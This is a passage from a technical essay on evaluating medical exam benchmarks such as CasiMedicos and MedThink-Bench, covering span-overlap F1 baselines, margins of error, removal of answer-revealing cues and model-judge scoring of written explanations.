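Alonso and colleagues report an average of 57.6 tokens for the explanation of the correct option and 170.25 for the whole commentary. At these lengths, returning the whole commentary gives a precision of 57.6/170.25, or 0.34, and an F1 of 2 × 0.34 × 1 / (0.34 + 1), or about 0.51. This figure is an illustration based on average lengths. The measured average F1 over all questions is probably somewhat higher, because a few very long commentaries pull up the average length, while every question counts equally in the score.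 The F1 varies widely between questions. It is 0.33 for the breast lump question and can reach 1 for the roughly one-fifth of commentaries that discuss only the correct option.

These commentaries also raise exact-match scores. If the reference span covers the entire text for about a fifth of the test questions, the program that returns everything scores about 20%. The best model in 2023 scored 41%. On F1, that model scored a little under halfway between 0.51 and a perfect score.

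SQuAD has this problem to a lesser degree. In an example that Goenaga and colleagues reproduce, the answer is "Destiny's Child" and the context is a paragraph of about 105 words on Beyoncé. Returning the whole paragraph would give an F1 of about 0.04. Readers used to SQuAD scores therefore expect a useless system to score close to zero, and will overestimate what a score of 74 on CasiMedicos means.

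Every benchmark of this kind should publish its models' results alongside a baseline, the score for returning the whole commentary. Anyone with the data can calculate this baseline in a few minutes without running a model. It also makes sources easier to compare. The models scored higher on MIR Asturias than on CasiMedicos, mostly because of giveaway cues, but the marked passages in MIR Asturias also tend to have more sentences. Without the baseline for each source, a reader can't tell whether longer passages contributed to the difference.

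Goenaga and colleagues found that models trained on MIR Asturias sometimes returned the entire commentary, or random text in brackets, when the cues they had learned to look for were missing. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit for this, so the average score hides some complete failures. It would therefore be useful to count how often a model returns more than, say, 90% of the text.

### What 119 questions can show

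The published test set has 119 questions. A different set of 119 questions from the same exams would give a somewhat different score, and how different depends on how much the scores vary from one question to the next. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.35, which is plausible when many answers get 1 and others get 0.3 or less. The 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × 0.35 / √119 ≈ 0.063

or about six points in either direction. A model that scores 74 could have a true average anywhere from 68 to 80.

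The test set in the 2023 experiments was even smaller. Nearly all the published exact-match percentages for CQ#E are multiples of 1/83, and those for the other arrangements are multiples of 1/87. The best score of 74.47 therefore seems to come from 83 questions, which gives a margin of about 7.5 points. The researchers also seem to have tested CQ#E on a slightly different set of questions from the other arrangements.

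Many of the differences between models are smaller than that. MarIA-base, a general Spanish model with less than a quarter of the parameters of XLM-RoBERTa-large, reached 73.82 in its best configuration, and the medical model bsc-bio reached 72.30. The highest score is also partly luck, because it is the best of 192 results on CasiMedicos (twelve models, four arrangements and four kinds of training). With so many results on the same small test, the best one is likely to come from a system that happened to suit those particular questions. Each configuration also used a single random seed, so the results don't show how much a score would change if the same model were trained again. To avoid selecting a lucky result, a team can choose its configuration on the validation set and run only that one on the test set.

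Comparing two models question by question is more informative than checking whether their separate margins of error overlap. Some commentaries are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of that shared difficulty. The margin then depends on how much the differences vary. With 119 questions, a four-point gap would be enough to separate the models if the standard deviation of the differences were 0.20, but the gap would have to be more than six points if it were 0.35. Other researchers can make this comparison only if the benchmark's users publish the score for every question as well as the average.

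Using the same 119 questions in four languages gives 476 scores, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a question with a confusing commentary in Spanish is likely to be confusing in Italian too. To reduce the margin of error to two points with the same spread of scores, a team would need nearly 1,200 different questions, almost twice as many as the largest version of CasiMedicos contains, including the training questions.

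### Alternatives to counting shared words

The simplest improvement is to compare positions instead of words. *MeeQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about meeting transcripts, does this because its answers are long. A word in the returned span then counts as shared only if the accepted answer includes that word at the same place in the text. The sentence about MRI gets 0 instead of 0.30, while the answer that contains both the right sentence and the one about MRI keeps its 0.75. This works better for exam commentary than ordinary word overlap, because the wrong passages are in the same text as the right one and use much of the same vocabulary. But returning everything still scores high, and the sound closing sentence gets 0 unless someone has marked it as a second acceptable answer.

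*Intersection over union* handles overlong answers better. It divides the number of words in both spans by the number in at least one of them. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for testing the passages that models give as reasons, counts an answer as correct if the result is above 0.5. The two-sentence answer about the lump scores 24/40, or 0.60, and passes. The whole commentary scores 24/122, or 0.20, and fails. At the average lengths in CasiMedicos, returning the whole commentary would score 0.34 and also fail. This measure works well for testing mainly whether the model found the right passage at all. But a pass-or-fail result ignores how close the answer was. It can also vary more from question to question, which on 119 questions can raise the margin of error from about six points to about nine.

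A team can also number the sentences and ask the model which ones explain the correct option. This removes most arguments about boundaries. In the kidney case, it would no longer matter whether the model includes the end of the doctor's sentence. About 90% of the marked passages in CasiMedicos are one or two sentences long, so little detail would be lost, although the team would have to extend passages that cover only part of a sentence to the whole sentence. The model should be allowed to choose more than one sentence, since nearly half of the passages have at least two. Results in *Why do you think that?* (2020) suggest that the right number depends on the material. On a fact-checking dataset, a system limited to one sentence did about as well as one that could use two (87.3 and 86.8 on the ERASER measure). On a reading-comprehension dataset, the two-sentence system did better (51.4 compared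 with 46.1).

Hospital records need a different measure. For *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional coders marked the text that justifies each billing code in a patient's records. These records can mention the same disease in many places, and some of the coders only had to mark enough evidence to support a code. A model that points to another mention of the disease may be equally correct. *MDACE* therefore adds *position-independent matching*, which accepts the same words anywhere in the record. However, this measure also treats "hr" meaning "heart rate" and "hr" meaning "hour" as the same. Exam commentaries are short and seldom repeat an argument word for word, so they gain little from this measure.

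MDACE also shows that exact match quickly becomes harsh as spans get longer. In a sample of 50 pieces of evidence, the model found 30 of the 33 single-word ones exactly, but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. It often returned part of the right phrase, such as "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease". The average reference span in CasiMedicos is 32 words, much longer than any of these phrases.

The choice of measure can change which model comes out ahead. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Gemini 2 Flash, a generative model from Google, and a small model trained on Gemini's output found the evidence for diagnosis codes in hospital discharge summaries. When only complete spans counted, the small model scored 26.5 and Gemini 18.2. When individual words counted, Gemini scored 29.4 and the small model 21.8. Li and colleagues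 think the small model had learned to mark complete terms more consistently. A user who wants to highlight whole phrases for a human coder would prefer the small model, while one who mainly wants to know whether a system finds the right area might prefer Gemini. It is best to choose the main measure before seeing the results and to report a second one as well.

A generative model writes its answer instead of choosing positions in the text, and it doesn't always copy the source exactly, so Li and colleagues needed a program to match the generated text to the original. Anyone giving the CasiMedicos task to a current generative model can avoid this step by asking for sentence numbers.

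The other lesson is to show the model what the annotators considered a complete answer. When Li and colleagues added human-marked examples from five cases to the instructions, Gemini's scores rose for all five codes they examined. For high blood pressure, its position-independent word score rose from 32.2 to 66.4. The examples presumably didn't add to Gemini's knowledge of high blood pressure, so much of the gain probably came from showing it which words the annotators tended to mark. A generative model that takes the CasiMedicos test without any examples could lose many points for the same reason, even if it always finds the right reason for the answer.

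## Removing cues that give the answer away

The most obvious giveaway cues in exam commentary are *verdicts*, phrases such as "answer 4 correct" or "this option is false" that mark an option as right or wrong. Researchers have deleted or hidden verdicts to see how much models' scores depend on them.

### One kidney case, two commentaries

CasiMedicos and MIR Asturias both have a commentary on the question about an 18-year-old whose kidney disease disappeared after a month of corticosteroids. The correct answer is minimal change disease, and the other options are amyloidosis, IgA nephropathy and Alport syndrome.

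The MIR Asturias writer first gives the reason, that the patient responds to corticosteroids, as is typical of minimal change disease, and then adds the verdict in brackets. The annotators marked exactly that sentence, including the brackets, so a program that returns the sentence containing the word "correct" would score an exact match.

The CasiMedicos doctor makes the same diagnosis without a verdict or an option number, so this program would find nothing. But the commentary names only the correct option out of the four, which is a weaker cue. In the English translation, a program that returns the sentence sharing the most words with any one option would pick the second sentence and get an F1 of 0.71. The commentary on the breast lump doesn't have this problem, since the doctor mentions ultrasound, mammography, MRI and a later check-up.

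### Deleting the verdicts from MIR Asturias

Goenaga and colleagues suspected that their models did much better on MIR Asturias than on CasiMedicos because of verdicts in the MIR Asturias text, such as "answer 4 correct". They deleted all of these by hand, then trained and tested the models again on the edited text. The table gives F1 for the CQ#E arrangement, averaged over the four kinds of training.

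| Model | MIR Asturias, original | MIR Asturias, verdicts deleted | Drop | CasiMedicos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXAes | 84.99 | 66.56 | 18.43 | 67.74 |
| eriBERTa | 85.14 | 70.97 | 14.17 | 68.91 |
| mDeBERTa-v3 | 80.89 | 62.84 | 18.05 | 68.00 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 83.67 | 67.10 | 16.57 | 72.75 |

The four models' average for MIR Asturias fell from 83.7 to 66.9, eliminating its advantage over CasiMedicos, which averaged 69.4. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the test set seems to have 117 questions, which gives a margin of error of about six points.

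The verdicts probably helped in two ways, neither of which has anything to do with medicine. In the kidney case, "answer 4 correct" shows which passage to choose and where the marked span ends. Before the deletion, these models averaged 69% exact match on MIR Asturias and 36% on CasiMedicos, so they found the boundaries far more often in MIR Asturias. Goenaga and colleagues report only F1 for the edited text, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from choosing the wrong passage and how much from misplacing the boundaries.

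Because the researchers retrained the models, the experiment shows how well a model can learn the task without verdicts. To find out how much an already trained model depends on verdicts, a team would have to test it on the edited text without retraining it.

Some MIR Asturias commentaries contain no verdicts. The researchers' error analysis found that models trained on the original text gave no usable answer for these commentaries. The models sometimes returned random bracketed text, which suggests that they had learned to look for the punctuation around a verdict.

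The same models also struggled with questions that ask for the false option, such as the one about the man with severe diarrhoea. In these questions, "incorrect" marks the right passage, but the models often returned one containing "correct". Such questions are common in the MIR, so this mistake could affect many answers.

A model could stop making this mistake, and raise its score, without learning any medicine. It is given the question, so it could learn a better shortcut, such as looking for "incorrect" whenever the question contains "FALSE".

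### Hiding the verdicts in CasiMedicos

Goenaga and colleagues conclude that the less regular style of CasiMedicos makes it the better test. But CasiMedicos also contains verdicts, which they didn't delete. Alonso and colleagues measured the effect of hiding the verdicts in a different task, where the model answers the exam question with the doctor's commentary as help. They compared the full commentary, the commentary with verdicts hidden, only the parts about the wrong options, and no commentary. The table shows the percentage of the 125 test questions that three of their combinations of model and language each answered correctly.

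| Text given to the model | Mistral, English, trained on CasiMedicos | BioMistral, Spanish, trained on CasiMedicos | LLaMA-2, Spanish, not trained on CasiMedicos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commentary | 94.4 | 93.6 | 77.6 |
| Verdicts hidden | 88.0 | 82.4 | 64.8 |
| Wrong options only | 81.6 | 72.0 | 31.2 |
| No commentary | 68.0 | 58.4 | 18.4 |

For the English Mistral model, the full commentary adds 26.4 points. Hiding the verdicts reduces this gain by 6.4 points, or 8 questions, which is a rough measure of how much the verdicts helped. The remaining 20 points come from the medical content and any cues that the masking missed.

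Eight questions is a small difference. If masking made the model lose 11 questions and gain 3 others, for example, the difference would not be significant on the usual paired test. But the other two models in the table lost more, 11.2 and 12.8 points, so the effect is probably real.

Giving Mistral only the explanations of the wrong options raised its accuracy by 13.6 points over giving it no commentary. As a measure of how well the model can work by elimination, this gain could be too high or too low. It could be too high because removing a passage can leave a cue. In the commentary on IgA nephropathy, the doctor numbers the remarks. Without the remark on the correct option, the text covers options 1, 2, 4 and 5, so a model could choose 3 just because it is missing. The gain could also be too low, since some commentaries explain only the correct option and removing that explanation leaves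 the model nothing to use for elimination.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024. A current model may answer nearly every question correctly without the commentary, which would keep all of these gaps small. A team repeating the experiment should include some weaker models.

### What the masking missed

Alonso and colleagues had GPT-4 replace the verdicts with a "hidden" tag in all 2,488 documents (622 in each of four languages). Measured against human annotation of 80 randomly chosen documents, GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.85. If its errors were evenly divided, it missed about 15% of the verdicts, and about 15% of the text it hid should have stayed.

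The IgA commentary, which the researchers print as an example, contains both kinds of error. GPT-4 hid "This option is false" but left "1: True" and "2: True". Because the question asks for the false statement, these labels rule out two of the five options and raise the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 33%. GPT-4 also hid the statement that a skin biopsy is "the diagnostic technique of choice", which is medical content. The measured effect of masking is too small when verdicts are left in and too large when medical content is removed. The F1 of 0.85 doesn't show which error mattered more.

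In span selection, a tag that replaces a verdict can also be a cue. If a doctor gives a verdict only on the correct option, a "hidden" tag marks the right passage as clearly as the word "correct" did. Deleting the phrase and repairing the sentence avoids this.

Even thorough masking can leave hints in the argument itself. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) describes an audit of 60 explanations of chess moves under four levels of masking. An automatic detector still found clues in 57% of them at each of the three lighter levels. It found none at the strictest level, but the researchers warn that a description of the strategy can still narrow down the move. The same is true of a doctor's explanation, since a good argument for ultrasound points to ultrasound even with the word masked, and removing that hint would mean removing the explanation.

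### Checks before a release

A team building a new benchmark can run the checks below in order. The limits are suggestions, since this kind of test has no established standards. With about 119 questions, the margin of error is around six points.

| Check | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|
| Search for verdicts, option numbers and wording repeated from the options | A program that uses only these cues beats one that picks a sentence at random |
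| Mask or delete the cues and repeat the search | The program still beats random choice, or a reader still finds a verdict |
| Run the models again | Scores fall by more than the margin of error (release only the masked version) |
| Remove the question | The score stays within the margin of error of the normal score |
| Shuffle the commentary's sentences | The score falls mainly on questions whose passage used to come first |
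| Return only the first sentence, or only the longest | Either rule comes within the margin of error of the best model |

The whole-commentary baseline belongs in the same report.

#### Searching, masking and running the models again

The search doesn't require a language model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used a list of text patterns to find where solutions to maths problems reveal the answer, and checked the method on 100 hand-labelled sentences. One pattern, the box that conventionally surrounds a final answer, accounted for 47% of the matches. Doctors phrase their verdicts in more varied ways, so a list of patterns will miss some. But a person can read a full test set of 119 commentaries in about four hours, at two minutes each.

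Wording repeated from the options is harder to deal with. Masking "minimal change disease" in the kidney case would remove the diagnosis the doctor is explaining. It is better to leave such wording in and report a separate score for questions whose commentary names only the correct option.

A study of court decisions shows why the first three checks are all necessary. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) had nine models classify decisions from five countries and compared them with a simple keyword search. One task was to tell Dutch judgments from advisory opinions. Because the documents usually contain the name of their own type, the search got 96% right, compared with 50% for always choosing the more common type. When Ovcharov masked these names, the search fell to 51%, which confirmed that the mask had worked. Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell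 by only 0.1 points. The cue had hidden large differences between the nine models, which were within 0.6 points of each other before the masking and up to 48 points apart afterwards.

Even when the search succeeds, the models may not be relying on the same cue. On a similar task with Polish decisions, the search got 66% and no model beat it by more than seven points, so the models seemed to be doing little more than matching keywords. With the names masked, the search dropped to 33% but the models still got 57 to 71%, so they could evidently do much of the task without the names.

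Someone should also read a sample of the new outputs. When the names were missing, Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a paragraph instead of one word. Ovcharov's program read only the first line, so the format of the answers caused part of the measured drop on some tasks.

#### Removing the question

Tests that withhold part of the input are older than today's language models. In natural language inference, a program has to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Researchers found that classifiers shown only the second sentence could do far better than always guessing the most common label, because the people who wrote the sentences had left patterns in them.

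Recent models also do well with only part of the input. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve models with only the answer options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. A model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily mean the question is faulty. In a sample of written reasoning where models tried this on ARC, they had guessed the original question in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore flags a question only if models answer it correctly from the options alone and the question they infer doesn't match the real one.

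That exception makes less sense for exam commentary. Doctors often restate the case, so a model can easily guess what the question was about. But the test is meant to measure whether the model can connect a reason to a question. If the model scores equally well without the question, it may just be finding the sentence in which the doctor recommends something, even if it guesses the question correctly. Removing the question should lower the score most on questions that ask for a false statement, because the commentary alone often doesn't reveal whether the candidate has to mark a true or a false statement. If the score doesn't fall most on those questions, the team probably missed a cue.

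Prompting a model without the question isn't enough to find these cues, because the model may not have learned which patterns to use. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, studied questions about images and videos. They divided each test set into parts, usually five, and tested each part with a text-only model trained on the others. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, training raised the model's score by 17.9 points, even though the model was given no videos. Before training, the model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), a benchmark designed to require the image. Training added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar, a difference that the untrained scores didn't show.

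For CasiMedicos, a team could train a small encoder on the commentaries and marked spans without the questions, using all 622 cases because 119 are too few to learn much from. A low score would not prove that the benchmark is free of shortcuts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that any one classifier gives only a lower bound on what another could exploit.

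Brown and colleagues also made a version of VSI-Bench without many of its easily guessed questions, removing 54% of the total. With 5,130 questions, the original was large enough to allow this. Removing half of a 119-question test would raise the margin of error to nearly nine points, so for exam commentary it is usually better to edit the text than to remove questions.

A related check is to remove the correct answer. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, replaced the correct option in some questions with a statement that none of the others was right. They also made some questions open-ended and, in others, had models list every true statement. With all these changes, the best model's score fell by 28.4 points in English and 31 in Polish. Shortcuts probably explain only part of the drop, because listing every true statement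 is also harder than choosing from ready-made combinations. A span-selection test could remove the reference passage from some commentaries and let the model answer that nothing in the text explains the correct option. This would identify models that select text even when the reason is missing.

#### Position and length

The marked span starts at the first word in both kidney commentaries, but much later in the commentary on the breast lump. If most spans in a dataset come early, a model can learn to favour the beginning. *HeQ* (2025), a Hebrew dataset in the style of SQuAD, and SQuAD both have somewhat more answers near the start of the text than near the end. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) proposes that search models learn position as a shortcut when position predicts relevance in the training data, and that spreading the positions of relevant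 text evenly removes the advantage of the shortcut.

Shuffling the sentences tests directly whether the model relied on position. If the reference span covers several sentences, the team should move them as a block to keep it intact. Some drop in performance is normal because shuffling also separates phrases such as "this option" or "however" from the sentences they depend on. If the model relied on position, the drop should be largest for spans that used to come first. Grouping the questions by where the span originally started helps show this. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) did so with SQuAD, in steps of 100 characters. With 119 questions, two or three groups are enough.

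The first-sentence and longest-sentence rules need only a few lines of code. On the English translations, returning the first sentence gets an F1 of 1.00 for the MIR Asturias commentary on the kidney case, 0.53 for the CasiMedicos commentary on the same case and 0.09 for the commentary on the breast lump. Returning the longest sentence gets 0.25, 0.19 and 0.25, respectively. Three commentaries are too few to estimate the average, but they show how well a simple rule can score when a writer always starts with the answer. If the first-sentence rule does nearly as well as the best model on the whole test set, shuffling the sentences before release is an easy remedy, as long as the commentaries still make sense to a human reader.

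## Scoring explanations that the model writes itself

When a model writes its own explanation instead of selecting spans from the doctor's, it can give the doctor's reason in other words, give a sound reason that the doctor left out, or repeat the doctor's reason and then add a mistake. Counting the words that the two explanations share can't reliably tell these cases apart.

Researchers compare the model's explanation with the expert's published one in three main ways. A program can calculate how similar the two texts are, a judge model can read both and give an overall verdict, or the judge model can count how many of the expert's reasoning steps appear in the model's explanation.

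### Measuring how similar two texts are

BLEU, which the Med-PaLM team distrusted, counts the word sequences that two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them, and combines precision and recall in a single score. BERTScore represents each word as a vector that depends on its context and compares the vectors, so a synonym can count as a near match.

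An invented example shows how misleading word matching can be. Suppose the reference is "Ultrasound is the best first test for women under 35."

| Model's sentence | Sound? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound is not the best first test for women under 35. | No | 0.95 |
| In young patients, dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. | Yes | 0 |

BERTScore would probably give the second sentence some credit. But it would also give the first a high score, because all but one of its words have an exact match.

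*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares automatic scores with human ratings. The researchers used Medbullets, a set of 308 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam that come with expert explanations. They told GPT-4 the correct answer and had it explain why that option was better than the others. For 30 of the questions, people with a master's or doctorate in medicine or healthcare rated the explanations for completeness, correctness and relevance. The researchers calculated how well these ratings correlated with eleven automatic scores. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

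The 33 correlations ranged from -0.37 to 0.32, and most were close to zero. All eleven correlations with completeness were negative. The highest correlation was between correctness and a score from G-Eval, which uses a language model as the grader. With 30 questions, a correlation has to be above about 0.36 or below about -0.36 to be distinguishable from chance, and only the correlation of -0.37 was.

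The study gives no reason to trust the automatic scores, but it doesn't prove they are useless. With so few questions, a measured correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true one of about 0.6. The ratings may also have varied too little to reveal a relationship, since GPT-4's average for correctness was 4.45, apparently out of 5.

Text similarity can at least identify a complete failure. MedAlpaca, one of the seven models Chen and colleagues tested, often returned fragments of the question instead of an explanation. Its average ROUGE-L on Medbullets was 0.11, while the other six models scored between 0.30 and 0.33. Some automatic scores can miss even this kind of failure. One score meant to measure consistency was highest for MedAlpaca, because text copied from the question is consistent with it.

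Chen and colleagues concluded that the field needed automatic measures that agree better with human judgments. Later work has mostly used models as judges, and the main question has become how much seeing an expert's reasoning improves their judgments.

### Counting the expert's reasoning steps

MedThink-Bench tests automatic scoring of the explanations that models write. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, took 500 questions from ten public datasets, including Medbullets and HEAD-QA, the forerunner of HEAD-QA v2. Medical experts selected questions that need several steps of reasoning, and ten experts then wrote out the steps. Two physicians worked on each question independently, and a third decided when they disagreed.

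To grade an explanation, the judge receives the question, the model's whole explanation and one of the expert's steps. It decides whether the explanation supports that step, and then does the same for the next one. The score for the question is its *step coverage*:

step coverage = expert steps that the explanation supports / all expert steps

A model's overall score is the average over all questions. The model's explanation can put the steps in any order, use any wording, and be much longer or shorter than the expert's version.

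In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a 62-year-old man has been in hospital for a week after a stroke when he develops a fever and a cough with pus. An X-ray shows a new infection in his right lung. The question is which microorganism is the most likely cause. The correct answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*, but Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.

| Expert's step | In the model's explanation? |
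|---|---|
| The blood results and the fever suggest a bacterial infection. | Yes |
| New symptoms a week after admission suggest pneumonia caught in hospital. | Yes |
| In early-onset cases without a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause. | No |

The step coverage is 2/3, or 0.67. An ordinary exam score would be 0, which would not show that the model recognised the type of pneumonia and went wrong only in naming the bacterium. Knowing this helps someone trying to improve the model, but 0.67 seems too high as a guide to whether to rely on its answers, since the wrong bacterium can lead to the wrong antibiotic.

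The example also shows that carefully written steps can be questionable. "Early-onset" usually means within the first four days in hospital, and this patient had been there for a week. A model that correctly called this a late-onset case and still chose *Staphylococcus aureus* might not get credit for the third step.

### How closely the judge agreed with experts

Zhou and colleagues had twelve models explain their answers to the 500 questions. Experts scored the explanations by counting how many of the necessary steps they contained. The researchers compared these scores with five text-similarity measures and with two versions of a model judge, both using GPT-4o-mini. One version was given the expert's steps, while the other estimated how many steps the question needed and then counted how many the explanation contained.

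| Grading method | Correlation with expert scores | Agreement with experts' ranking of the models | Lowest and highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | -0.17 to 0.45 | -0.39 to 0 | Depends on the measure |
| Judge without the expert's steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.82 and 0.91 |
| Judge with the expert's steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.48 and 0.77 |
| Experts | – | – | 0.45 and 0.76 |

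The ranking column gives Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models. Twelve models form 66 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.88 means the judge with the steps put about four pairs in the wrong order. A tau of 0.06 means the judge without them got about 31 pairs wrong, which is hardly better than chance.

Without the expert's steps, the judge was also far too generous. It gave even the weakest model an average of 0.82, higher than the experts' average for the best model. A likely reason is that a judge that has to work out what a good answer requires can easily treat what the explanation already contains as sufficient.

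BERTScore reversed part of the ranking. It gave its highest score to Med42-70B, which the experts ranked last of the twelve models, and its lowest to HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, which the judge given the expert's steps ranked second.

Machine grading was also much faster. Experts took an average of 3,708 minutes, or about 62 hours, while GPT-4o-mini, the judge behind the correlations in the table, took 52 minutes and cost $0.80. The often-quoted figure of 311 minutes is for a different judge, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B. If the experts' time is for one model's 500 explanations, they spent about 7.4 minutes on each. At that rate, reading 90 explanations would take about 11 hours, compared with the three hours estimated earlier from a guess of two minutes each.

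The judge's mistakes partly cancelled out, so an average over 500 questions can be close to the experts' average even when the score for a single explanation is far from theirs. The experts disagreed with about 15% of the credit the judge gave, and the judge withheld about 16% of the credit they would have given. In one case, the judge credited a line of reasoning that the model later rejected. In another, it marked a point as missing although the experts found it in the text.

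#### What the correlations leave open

The correlations are high for this kind of work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations between judges and experts of 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. But the experts in MedThink-Bench did much the same task as the judge. The preprint lists ten people who took part in both annotation and human evaluation. The published article describes these evaluators as checking whether each annotated step was present, but elsewhere describes them as deciding for themselves which steps were necessary. Either way, they probably had in mind steps similar to those given to the judge. The high correlation therefore shows that a model can count these steps almost as a doctor would, but it is weaker evidence that the count captures everything a doctor would want from an explanation.

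Both judges counted steps, so the experiment also doesn't compare this method with giving an overall verdict based on the same reference. The gain came from the expert text, and a judge that used this text to give a single verdict might have done as well.

More importantly for a team with published commentary, the experts wrote the steps specifically for grading. The results show that a good reference makes a judge much more reliable, but leave open whether explanations written for students are good enough to be that reference. CasiMedicos doctors, for example, often leave out reasons a judge would need.

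New steps also have the advantage that a model can't have memorised them. Zhou and colleagues estimated that MedGemma-27B had seen about a quarter of the questions during training. On 200 questions it showed no signs of having seen, its accuracy dropped noticeably but its reasoning score hardly changed. A test based on the MIR lacks this protection because the commentary is public too.

### Dangerous additions and how to penalise them

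Step coverage only measures whether the expert's steps are present, so nothing else in the explanation can lower the score. In the pneumonia example, Llama made a small mistake that did not lower its score. It described the patient's white blood cell count of 8,900 as slightly raised, although the normal adult range is roughly 4,500 to 11,000.

A more serious mistake would also leave the score unchanged. Suppose a model gives all three expert steps, chooses *Staphylococcus aureus*, and adds, "Penicillin alone is enough, because this bacterium is almost never resistant to it." In fact, most strains are resistant. A doctor who followed this advice could leave a patient's severe pneumonia without effective treatment, but the step coverage would still be 3/3, or 1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't assess potential harm.

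To catch this, the judge also has to check each statement in the model's text. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) describes a system that scores each sentence of a model's explanation on how well it agrees with the reference reasoning and how much it contributes to the answer. On 355 sentences, the judge's scores had 84.8% alignment with a medical student's.

However, a sentence that isn't in the reference may still be true, especially if the reference is short. A penalty for every unmatched sentence would punish models for knowing more than the doctor wrote down. It is better to penalise only false statements and to distinguish dangerous ones from minor ones. One possible formula is:

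score = step coverage - 0.1 × minor errors - 0.5 × dangerous errors

with a minimum of 0. The table applies it to Llama's explanation and to three invented ones.

| Explanation | Step coverage | Minor errors | Dangerous errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's explanation | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| All three steps | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All three steps, plus the advice on penicillin | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
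| Two steps, plus the advice on penicillin | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

The weights are a matter of judgement. With these weights, a complete explanation that contains dangerous advice scores lower than Llama's incomplete one. That seems to me a minimum requirement, but not every user would agree. A team should therefore publish coverage and the number of errors separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

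A fixed deduction also works better than scoring the share of statements that are true. Three of the four statements in the explanation with the penicillin advice are true, so the share is 75%. If the model added six harmless true statements, the share would rise to 90%, although the advice would be just as dangerous.

None of the expert's steps mention penicillin, so the judge has to rely on its own medical knowledge to recognise the error, as it does when it has no reference at all. Lasik and colleagues studied disagreements between experts and model judges on open-ended versions of Polish exam questions, and found that the judges relied more on surface overlap with the reference and often missed errors outside its scope.

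False alarms also become more likely as explanations get longer. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of true sentences, independently of one another, an explanation with ten true sentences has a 26% chance of losing marks by mistake. A doctor should therefore check the statements that the judge flags as dangerous. This takes far less reading than grading every explanation, but it doesn't catch errors that the judge missed.

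### Giving one overall verdict

An overall verdict doesn't require a list of steps. The judge reads the model's explanation and the reference and decides whether they match. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, combine this decision with the answer key in a *joint score*:

| Answer | Explanation | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | 0 |
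| Right | Doesn't match the references | 0.5 |
| Right | Matches at least one reference | 1 |

Llama's explanation of the pneumonia case would therefore get 0 instead of 0.67. This scale suits users who don't want to reward reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. A model that guesses among four options and never gives a matching explanation averages 0.125.

The average can hide large differences between models, however. Suppose one model answers 90% of the questions correctly but gives a matching explanation for only half of those answers. Its joint score is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.675. A second model answers 70% correctly, and 65% of all its answers are correct with a matching explanation. Its score is 0.65 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5, which is also 0.675. A student would probably learn more from the second model, while someone who only needs the right option would prefer the first. Reporting accuracy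 and the share of matching explanations separately makes this difference visible.

#### What a second reference adds

The scale comes from *MedExQA* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 965 questions in five fields, including clinical psychology and speech language pathology. Three people with master's degrees in health subjects rated models' answers and explanations on 25 of the questions as 0, 0.5 or 1. Warner and colleagues used a model judge to rate explanations so that they could apply a similar scale to the 940 test questions.

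Each question in MedExQA has two reference explanations. Kim and colleagues included the second because people can express the same reason in different ways, and they report that scoring against several explanations agrees better with human assessment than scoring against one. They used the automatic measures BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR (which also accepts synonyms) and BERTScore. A second wording helps most with measures like these, because it gives a sound paraphrase another chance to match.

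A model judge can recognise a paraphrase, so a second reference explanation is more useful if it gives a different reason than if it only rewords the first. For the woman with the breast lump, one reference might give the rule about age and the other the point about dense tissue, so the model being tested could get full marks for either. The people who checked MedExQA made sure that the two explanations differed in writing style, but they may still give the same reason.

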